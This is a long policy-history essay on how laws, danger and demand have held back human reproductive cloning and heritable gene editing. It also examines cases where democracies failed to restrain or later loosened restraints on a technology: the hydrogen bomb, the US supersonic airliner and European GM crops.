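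In Britain, an Act of 1990 required a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to create or use a human embryo in a laboratory, and ministers assumed that the Authority would refuse to license reproductive cloning. The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued in court that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined embryos in terms of fertilisation and no sperm fertilises a cloned egg. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001, and The Independent reported in *Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules* that nothing could now stop scientists in Britain from legally cloning a baby.

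Parliament closed the gap in nineteen days with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. Six weeks later the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the High Court's ruling, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Cloned Embryos*. The House of Lords upheld that decision in 2003, which meant that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along.

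A government with a secure majority can legislate that quickly. Parliament's vote earlier in 2001 to allow research on cloned embryos under licence also helped, because it left only reproductive cloning to decide.

### Why Congress never passed a ban

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he would open a clinic to clone people before Congress could outlaw it. Within weeks the Senate had two rival bills. Senators Bond and Frist wanted to ban creating a human embryo by nuclear transfer for any purpose. Senators Feinstein and Kennedy wanted to ban only placing such an embryo in a uterus.

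The Senate debate of 11 February, printed in the Congressional Record as *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998), contains almost no disagreement about cloned children. "We are all against human cloning," said Connie Mack, a Republican from a family with a long history of cancer, before urging colleagues to block Bond's bill because it might stop medical research. Strom Thurmond, one of the most conservative senators, also urged them to block it, mentioning his daughter's diabetes. Bond replied that once laboratories had cloned embryos, implanting one would be simple and the government could not police it. The motion to take up his bill needed 60 votes and failed, 42 to 54.

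Bond put into the record a letter from the biologist Joel Brind, who called the Feinstein approach "worse than no legislation at all". Brind argued that a law that allowed cloned embryos but forbade anyone to implant them would require scientists to destroy human lives. Many researchers thought a total ban was worse than no law, because it would make criminals of people looking for cures. When both sides prefer no law to the other's bill, neither has much reason to compromise. Opponents of embryo research may also have calculated that a narrow ban would reduce the public alarm that was building support for the broad one.

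The House of Representatives passed a ban on both reproductive and research cloning on 31 July 2001 by 265 votes to 162, after voting 249 to 178 against an amendment to permit research cloning, according to *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet*. NIH's *Cloning* counts twelve cloning bills in that Congress, seven against reproductive cloning alone and five against both kinds. The Senate was about evenly divided, and talks on holding a vote collapsed in June 2002. The House passed its ban again in 2003, and the Senate again did not act. The campaigner Marcy Darnovsky told New Hampshire Public Radio in 2013 that "all the other issues got completely swamped" by the abortion controversy.

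The same dispute prevented a worldwide treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations ban reproductive cloning. No member state opposed such a ban, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, but the United States and others insisted on banning research cloning as well. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration asking states to outlaw every form of human cloning insofar as it conflicts with "human dignity and the protection of human life".

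The United Nations vote was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members supported the measure. Britain, China and India voted no but repeated that they opposed cloning a child. Singapore's delegate complained that the original plan for a treaty had been hijacked.

### What the United States had instead

Since 1996, Congress has attached a clause to the health budget, the Dickey Amendment, that forbids using the money to create human embryos for research or to destroy them. Neither this clause nor Clinton's order restricted private money, which a clinic would have used.

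The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over private attempts to clone humans. In 2001 it told researchers that nobody could try to clone a person without its permission, arguing that cloned embryos fall under the laws on drugs and biological products. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, a 2006 briefing for Congress, reports that some legal scholars found little basis for treating an embryo as a drug. The biotechnology industry and fertility doctors accepted the FDA's claim, largely because they preferred FDA oversight to a new law.

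The claim had at least one effect. Clonaid had set up a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, backed by a lawyer who hoped to clone his dead baby son. The company was founded by the leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth. FDA investigators visited the laboratory in April 2001, and it closed soon afterwards.

By April 2006, thirteen states had banned reproductive cloning. Six of those also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it. The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, a 2015 survey, found no law on human cloning in Alabama or Alaska. A ban proposed in New York was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A05987* (2025). Louisiana's ban expired in July 2003, and nobody reported a cloning clinic opening there.

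### Could anyone have cloned a person?

For most of this period, laws were almost certainly not what prevented human reproductive cloning. In 2001 the company Advanced Cell Technology put body-cell nuclei into 19 human eggs, and none of the resulting embryos grew beyond about six cells. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk announced stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but his university found that he had fabricated the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon produced the first real stem cells of this kind in 2013. The group had tried for years to clone a monkey and failed.

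An embryo that yields stem cells may still not be able to develop into a healthy baby, and most cloned animal embryos never become healthy animals. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, of which 29 developed well enough to transfer to ewes. In 2018, teams at an institute in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned from body cells, followed by another group in 2019.

| Animal | Source of the nucleus | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
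|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, 1996 | Adult ewe | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Dog, 2005 | Adult dog | 1,095 | 123 | 2, one of which died at three weeks |
| Monkey, 2018 | Fetus | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Monkey, 2018 | Adult monkey | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |
| Monkey, 2019 | Young monkey | 325 | 65 | 5 |

The monkeys cloned from a fetus were the easiest to produce, but people who talk about cloning usually want to copy someone already born. At the 2019 success rate, a clinic would need about thirteen surrogate mothers for each baby. Most would miscarry or never become pregnant, so no respectable doctor would propose this even if it were legal.

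The people who did announce attempts were on the fringe of medicine or outside it, and nobody has confirmed any of their claims. Clonaid claimed in December 2002 that a cloned girl, Eve, had been born, and later claimed twelve more babies. It never released a genetic test, saying the parents feared losing custody. Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, claimed three cloned pregnancies in 2002, which his former partner Panos Zavos disputed. Zavos announced in January 2004 that he had implanted a cloned embryo himself, and two weeks later that the pregnancy had failed.

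### Would anyone have wanted to?

Supporters of reproductive cloning mostly had infertile couples in mind, but by 1997 few of those couples needed it. Since the early 1990s, doctors could inject a single sperm into an egg, which allowed men with very few sperm to become fathers. Donated eggs and sperm helped most other patients, and couples at risk of passing on a disease could have their embryos tested. The remaining candidates for cloning were people who could produce no eggs or sperm and would not use a donor's, parents who had lost a child, and people who wanted a copy of themselves.

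Some of them might have paid well. Pet owners spend about $50,000 to clone a dog, often after the original has died, and the lawyer in West Virginia was prepared to finance a laboratory. But nobody could have tested the market for cloned children without first producing some, so low demand is only a plausible guess.

The history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) better illustrates how much demand matters. Many people found IVF repugnant before the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. The US government then declined to fund research on it for more than a decade, because a rule required approval from an ethics board that no longer existed. Private clinics opened anyway, the first American IVF baby was born in 1981, and the disgust faded. Neither early revulsion nor a refusal of public money will hold back a procedure that works reasonably well and many people want.

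Revulsion at cloning has lasted longer than revulsion at IVF did. About one in ten Americans tells Gallup that cloning humans is morally acceptable, and that share has changed little since 2001. But people have never seen a healthy cloned child, and seeing healthy IVF babies did much to change their minds about IVF.

### Danger, disgust, money or law?

All four causes work against cloning, so their effects are hard to separate. If criminal law had been decisive, attempts should have clustered where no ban applied. No confirmed attempt has come from Alabama, which has no ban, or from any country without one, which suggests that the outcome so far did not depend on statutes. This is only weak evidence, because the FDA and state medical boards can also act against a doctor in Alabama, and a doctor who succeeded might keep quiet.

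We would learn more about what has prevented human cloning if the technique became safer, with monkey cloning about as reliable as ordinary fertility treatment. If clinics in permissive countries then began to offer it to people, that would show that medical danger had been the main obstacle. If they could offer it but found no customers, the main obstacle would have been a lack of demand. If customers travelled there from countries with bans, the bans would have been holding some people back. In the meantime, the records of fertility clinics and their investors could show how many patients asked for cloning and why doctors refused, but no one seems to have collected them.

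On present evidence, medical danger was the main barrier to human reproductive cloning. Low demand probably also mattered, because it gave companies little reason to spend money on making the procedure safer for people. The law mainly kept reputable clinics from experimenting and, in Nitro, may have stopped an attempt that would very likely have failed.

Demand for human cloning could still grow. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of a start-up, R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" of people as replacement bodies, an account that Futurism summarised. According to Silicon Canals, the company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false". Whether or not the report is accurate, a source of perfectly matched organs would appeal to people who don't want a cloned child, and better fertility treatment would not meet that demand.

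Judged by the four questions, human reproductive cloning is a weaker precedent than its long record suggests. It was not feasible when most of the bans passed, and few people wanted it. Concern about harm was sincere and nearly universal, but technical failure would have prevented cloning for at least the first fifteen years even without the bans. The rules constrained only a handful of people. Some of them went abroad or claimed to, but none proved that they had succeeded. Research cloning, which many scientists did want, remained legal in Britain and in much of the United States.

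## What holds back heritable gene editing, and is it holding?

Heritable gene editing has already produced children, while nobody has shown that human cloning has. A Chinese scientist announced the first two in November 2018. Since then the tools have become more accurate and investors have put tens of millions of dollars into start-ups, but there has been no confirmed birth of an edited child outside his project.

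### Why an edit to an embryo is inherited

The usual tool is CRISPR, a method developed in 2012 that uses a guided enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell repairs the cut, and the repair changes the sequence. If a scientist does this to a newly fertilised egg, the change passes to the cells that descend from it, including those that form eggs or sperm, so the child can pass it on. When doctors edit a patient's blood or liver cells instead, the patient's children do not inherit the change.

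The editing enzyme may cut in the wrong place and damage another gene. It may also miss some cells if the embryo has already begun to divide. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) gives the example of an edit against liver disease, which might fail if the unedited cells went on to form the liver. Scientists can remove and test a few cells, but testing them all would destroy the embryo. Newer methods called base editing and prime editing are more precise. Most scientists still think it is too early to use edited embryos to make babies, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

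### A treaty and seventy-five prohibitions

The oldest binding international rule is the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. Its Article 13 permits changes to a person's genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. The treaty covers 29 European countries, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Britain and Germany never joined, but both have their own criminal laws. The German law, from 1990, carries a sentence of up to five years in prison.

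*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the most complete survey of national rules. It covers laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties from 106 countries, and sorts the countries by whether they allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

| Rule on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 |
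| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Unclear | 3 |
| No rule | 28 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |

Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but they published the documents and passages they relied on, so anyone can check the classifications. A bigger problem is that the survey counts a guideline as a prohibition even if nobody can go to prison for ignoring it. China and Japan both had such guidelines in 2018. The survey also doesn't cover about 90 countries.

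The rules for laboratory work are much looser. Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that, in the same survey, 23 countries prohibited editing embryos that nobody would implant, 11 expressly allowed it, and most had no rule. By treating research and reproduction separately, most countries have avoided the dispute that blocked a cloning ban in Congress. But scientists can then legally keep making the technique safer, which could weaken support for the ban, because danger is the reason most people give for it.

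### How the US budget rider works

The United States was for some time the exception. In 2014 *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reported that thirteen of fourteen countries surveyed prohibited changes to the human germline. The fourteenth was the United States, where the FDA could in principle have approved a trial. Congress closed that route in December 2015 with a rider, a clause attached to the law that funds the FDA. It never mentions a crime, and it works through the ordinary procedure for testing drugs:

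1. The FDA treats an edited embryo intended for pregnancy as a biological product, which nobody may give to a patient without its permission.
2. To test an unapproved product on people, a company must submit an application. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects.
3. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. It adds that the law will treat any such application as never received.
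4. The 30 days therefore never start, and anyone who goes ahead breaks the older law against using unapproved products.

This rule requires permission but bars the only body that can grant it from reviewing applications. Unlike the ban on federal funding of embryo research, it also applies to privately funded work.

A spending law covers one fiscal year, so the rider expires each autumn unless Congress renews it or passes a stopgap that carries the old terms forward. Inertia favours the rider, because Congress has to fund the FDA and the clause stays in the funding bill unless someone takes it out. A House subcommittee did leave it out of a draft in May 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, describe the version in the House bill for fiscal 2027, which passed on 4 June 2026. They suggest that it may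 be a step towards tighter limits, though it mainly continues what Congress has done every year since 2015.

The weak point is the first step, the FDA's claim that an edited embryo is a drug. The agency made the same claim about cloned embryos, and some legal scholars doubted it then. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. That ruling would help a clinic challenge the FDA's claim, but no clinic has tried.

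### He Jiankui

Scientists had meanwhile set out their own position at a series of international summits. The first, in Washington in December 2015, called it irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Most other professional bodies took a similar view in statements that, like the summit's, were not binding. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review of 61 such statements, found that most opposed heritable editing at that time and few offered even tentative, conditional support.

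He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, was already working to create gene-edited babies. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Some people are born without working copies and resist most strains of HIV. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018, and a third child was born the next year. The data he presented suggested that neither twin had the natural protective variant and that one still had a working copy of the gene. The children did not need the edit, because clinics can wash sperm to avoid transmitting the virus.

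Several people outside China knew about He's work. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, heard about the pregnancy in April 2018 and wrote back that he disapproved. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had known of He's plans, and some had warned him against them. None of these people is known to have told the Chinese authorities, perhaps partly because they had no obvious place to report it. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed measures that included a confidential way to report such work. It also proposed a review after three years, but had published none by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

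The news broke on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, where He was due to speak. The organisers condemned him, but in their closing statement they also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. This line was softer than the one in 2015, even though the scandal had broken that same week.

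Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade editing embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics papers, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. His colleagues received shorter sentences, one suspended.

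China then passed the missing law, which since March 2021 has made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The civil code that took effect that January also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. According to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, China limited early trials of new biomedical technologies to top-tier hospitals in May 2026 and raised the penalties, although those rules mainly concern treatments for patients.

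He's experiment shows that the restraints in place in 2018 could do little to stop one determined person with a laboratory and willing patients. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature that October. Encouragingly, nobody has reported that he went ahead.

### Two calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call to pause recombinant DNA work. The group wanted each government to promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow it if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established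 that its own people broadly agreed. Laboratory research would continue throughout.

The NIH supported the call for a moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, did not sign it. She preferred strict rules because she thought a moratorium would have no clear end and offer no route to responsible use. Her objection about the lack of a clear end does not quite fit this proposal, which had a fixed term. David Baltimore, who took part in the 1974 pause, worried that firm rules would be hard to undo once the science had moved on.

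No government adopted the plan. The American and British academies of science sponsored a commission instead, and its September 2020 report described how a country might approve a few cases under strict conditions. Sherkow, Soni and colleagues collected responses from some three dozen experts in *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The experts disagreed about what the report got right and what it left out. The third summit, in London in March 2023, was more cautious than the second, concluding that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

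The second call came in May 2025, from two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. They asked for a ten-year moratorium, twice as long as the one proposed in 2019. Their members edit the cells of living patients, so they have a commercial reason to protect their field from another scandal. They also know better than most people how often edits go wrong.

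### The start-ups

Only rogue scientists had challenged the restraint on heritable gene editing until 2025, when three American start-ups came to public notice: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent years editing embryos in Oregon, said in Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* that he had seen no commercial interest before then.

Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded. It raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). The Wall Street Journal named Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as another backer, and reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Before founding Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few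 thousand dollars.

Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Its scientists legally test gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry disease mutations. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rider. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the company.

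Critics doubt that preventing disease is the real market. Undark reports that at a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, about a hundred investors, scientists and would-be parents discussed editing embryos for intelligence and strength as well as health. Fyodor Urnov, who develops gene-editing treatments at the University of California, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies this. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who thinks the technique may one day help some families, is more worried that a hurried mistake would set the field back.

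### Has any country loosened its rules?

South Africa came closest to permitting heritable editing. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on the practice, which some scholars took as permission. The national ethics council said it had not authorised any such treatment, and it withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates protested. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. The next month, Wits University reported that no country had a law explicitly permitting heritable editing.

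The Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously, scientists could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. The new law kept the ban on heritable changes, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reported. Reproductive use was already off limits but carried no penalty. Penalties begin in July 2027, and basic research remains legal under ministry supervision, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*.

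### Britain's licensed exception

Britain has allowed one kind of heritable change, mitochondrial donation, under licence. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry 37 genes, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, heart failure or early death. In the procedure, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. They don't edit any genes, but a daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

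Parliament approved the technique in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons, after years of scientific reviews and public consultation. The fertility regulator licensed one centre, in Newcastle, in 2017, and still decides each case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births. The regulator had approved 35 couples and the team had treated 22 women, according to Mediafax's *Opt bebeluşi sănătoşi s-au născut în Marea Britanie*. None of the children showed signs of mitochondrial disease, though one had a slightly raised level of faulty mitochondria.

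There was reason for the caution. MIT Technology Review's *Three-parent baby technique could create babies at risk of severe disease* (2023) reported on two babies conceived elsewhere, in whom the mother's mitochondria rose from less than 1% of the total in the embryo to about 50% and 72%. Both mothers had been treated for infertility and had healthy mitochondria, so the children should be fine. If the mothers had carried mitochondrial disease, the treatment might have failed. More recent British data have also made some specialists reconsider the risks, according to UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*.

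In the United States, the budget rider also blocks mitochondrial donation. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, got round it for the technique's first birth, in 2016, by creating the embryo in New York and transferring it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA had refused to meet him about a trial, citing the rider, and in 2017 it told him to stop marketing the technique. The rider therefore kept him from carrying out the full procedure in the United States without preventing patients from travelling abroad for it.

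People in Britain also seek mitochondrial replacement abroad. A British couple who wanted a second child paid an American company tens of thousands of dollars for access to the procedure overseas, and patients have travelled to a clinic in Albania for it, according to UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT*. Most of the demand abroad seems to come from infertility, which Britain's licence does not cover because it is limited to inherited mitochondrial disease. R. Alta Charo, an American bioethicist, expects people to travel abroad for edited embryos too.

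### Who loses from the restraint?

Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases that an early edit might have prevented. Treating a patient after birth can cost millions of dollars and provoke dangerous immune reactions. Even after doctors edit a patient's own cells, the patient can still pass the mutation to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

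But very few couples need an edit to avoid having a child with a serious single-gene disease, because clinics can already test IVF embryos and transfer an unaffected one. If one parent has a single copy of a gene that causes disease on its own, half the embryos should be unaffected. If both parents are healthy carriers of a disease such as cystic fibrosis, which takes two faulty copies, three-quarters should be. The chance that a couple finds no unaffected embryo depends on how many embryos they can test.

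| Embryos tested | No unaffected embryo, one faulty copy causes disease | No unaffected embryo, two faulty copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.1% |

Every embryo will inherit a genetic disease only if both parents have the same disease caused by two copies of a faulty gene, or if one parent has two copies of a faulty gene that causes disease even when only one copy is inherited. Such couples are very rare.

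The table makes testing look easier than it is, because many transferred embryos never become a baby. Nicole Ezra, who told her story to NPR, had most of her large intestine removed at thirteen because of an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer. Half of her embryos should not inherit it. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had found one healthy embryo, and she miscarried. They have since invested in Origin Genomics and given it three of their affected embryos. If editing worked, it could help couples like them by making more of their embryos usable, but at present it would replace the inherited disease with an unknown risk.

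Editing would bring far greater benefits if it could prevent common diseases. Peter Visscher and colleagues argued in *Nature* in January 2025 that changing a handful of well-chosen variants could greatly lower a person's risk of conditions such as heart disease or diabetes. Their result comes from a model that assumes scientists know which variants cause the disease. The South African experts cited by Wits University say that nobody yet knows which combinations to edit. So the restraint has kept few families from having a healthy child so far, but it will affect more of them if editing becomes reliable.

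### Stronger than cloning, so far

Gene editing differs from cloning most on feasibility, the first of the four questions. He Jiankui started with eight couples and ended with three children. Any capable IVF laboratory could probably have repeated what he did, so technical failure does not explain why nobody has. Part of the reason is that demand was weak until 2025.

Concern about harm is the main reason for the laws. It also deters people where there are no such laws, since a doctor who injured a child could face ruin anywhere. But the laws have restricted people who wanted to proceed. Zhang could not offer his technique in New York, and Origin Genomics cannot sell what it hopes to develop unless Congress changes the law.

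The European treaty dates from 1997, and the American rider has lasted eleven years. No one has shown that embryo editing has moved to a more permissive country, although mitochondrial donation has. Governments agree for now partly because the procedure is unsafe, and *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that they will diverge if it proves safe and effective. The companies are trying to prove that it is. Baylis and colleagues counted at least 28 countries that had no rule against it.

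## When did democracies fail to restrain a technology, or abandon the restraint?

The limits on heritable gene editing have held so far. But democratic governments have also rejected restraints that their own advisers wanted, and have loosened others that had lasted for years. The five cases below are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate, but they help explain why some attempts at restraint fail.

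### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. On 23 September President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, years earlier than most Americans had expected. Less than two weeks later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed responding with a hydrogen bomb project as large as the wartime atomic one.

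The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee's report of 30 October estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). None of the eight members present would endorse that effort. They wrote that the bomb's power had no upper limit and that using it would kill huge numbers of civilians. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because American instruments could probably detect a foreign test.

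The commissioners split three to two against building the bomb, according to their memorandum to Truman in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Henry Smyth, who opposed it, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean replied that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Dean and Strauss wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and build the bomb if the talks failed.

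Truman passed the question to the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting, they recommended that he proceed. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision for The New York Review of Books in 1982. By his account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said "we have no choice". The public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), said only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The United States tested its first device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed less than a year later.

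Secrecy hurt the opponents of the hydrogen bomb. Very few people knew that the government was considering it, and even George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. When it didn't, they kept quiet as instructed and left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters, including Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and could press Truman directly.

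On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson accidentally revealed the secret while arguing on television for tighter secrecy. He mentioned that scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, argues that this probably forced Truman to decide, because Congress and the public strongly favoured the bomb once they heard of it. Truman told Lilienthal that all the talk had left him no alternative. An open debate would therefore probably not have stopped the bomb.

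But it might have revealed a third option. Bundy thought that Fermi and Rabi's idea amounted to a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which each side could have verified from outside the other's territory. Nobody presented this option to Truman, and it could have prevented the weapon only if both sides had agreed before the first test. Stalin might not have agreed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued their own work.

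Waiting might still have been safe. According to Bundy, the weapons physicist Herbert York showed that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet test and still caught up in time, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted this as a technical judgement but thought no president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

Few of the usual democratic checks applied to the US decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which is often cited to show that democracies can't hold back from a race. The advisers had no power to decide, the commissioners left the decision to the president, and the courts and voters had no part in it. Congress could have objected, but its most influential members on the subject wanted the bomb.

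### The supersonic airliner

In 1971 the United States also dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union soon began work on the Tupolev Tu-144. President Kennedy committed the United States to building a bigger and faster rival in 1963, and Boeing won the contract in 1966.

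An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people along its whole route hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government sent military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to see how people would react. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the physicist William Shurcliff began spending his evenings writing letters against the supersonic airliner in 1967 and founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Environmental groups joined him, and some scientists warned that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer. Economists with views as different as Milton Friedman's and Paul Samuelson's opposed the subsidy. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46,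 although President Nixon wanted to continue it.

The government was paying most of the aircraft's development cost, and Boeing wouldn't go on without that money. Opponents therefore only had to persuade Congress not to renew the funding. Congress did not ban the aircraft. A ban would have had to get through both houses and past a president who supported the project.

Supporters of the American supersonic airliner had warned that leaving the market to foreigners would mean losing jobs and prestige. Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with their own airliners, but they found hardly any market and gained very little. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Only two airlines ever bought Concorde, and they retired it in 2003. The Tribune's *US plans return to supersonic flights; to reverse 53-year-old ban* attributes the retirement to high operating costs.

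In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civilian supersonic flight over American land. Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde a few months earlier, so the ban alone does not explain the aircraft's commercial failure. It did limit where Concorde was useful, because the aircraft had to slow down before reaching the coast. The ban also applied however quiet an aircraft was, so a company that reduced the sonic boom still could not fly supersonic over land.

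The ban outlasted Concorde but may soon end. President Trump ordered the FAA to lift it on 6 June 2025, and the agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that under the proposal an aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if its boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by almost 2 pounds. A pilot can meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the boom back upwards. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in early 2025. The method works only at speeds well below Concorde's, so an airliner using it would save much less time.

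The ban is still in force. The public had until 17 August to comment, and Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) predicted that environmental and noise groups would object. Popular Science complains that the FAA proposed the change before anyone had tested how communities would react to the new aircraft. A second rule will cover noise at take-off and landing, and the FAA aims to finish both by the middle of 2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill to end the ban in March 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by August.

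### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added, often from another species. American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in the autumn of 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. Officials had assured the public for years that the beef was safe. This left people unwilling to trust similar assurances about GM food, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Environmental groups campaigned against GM food, and by 1999 many supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

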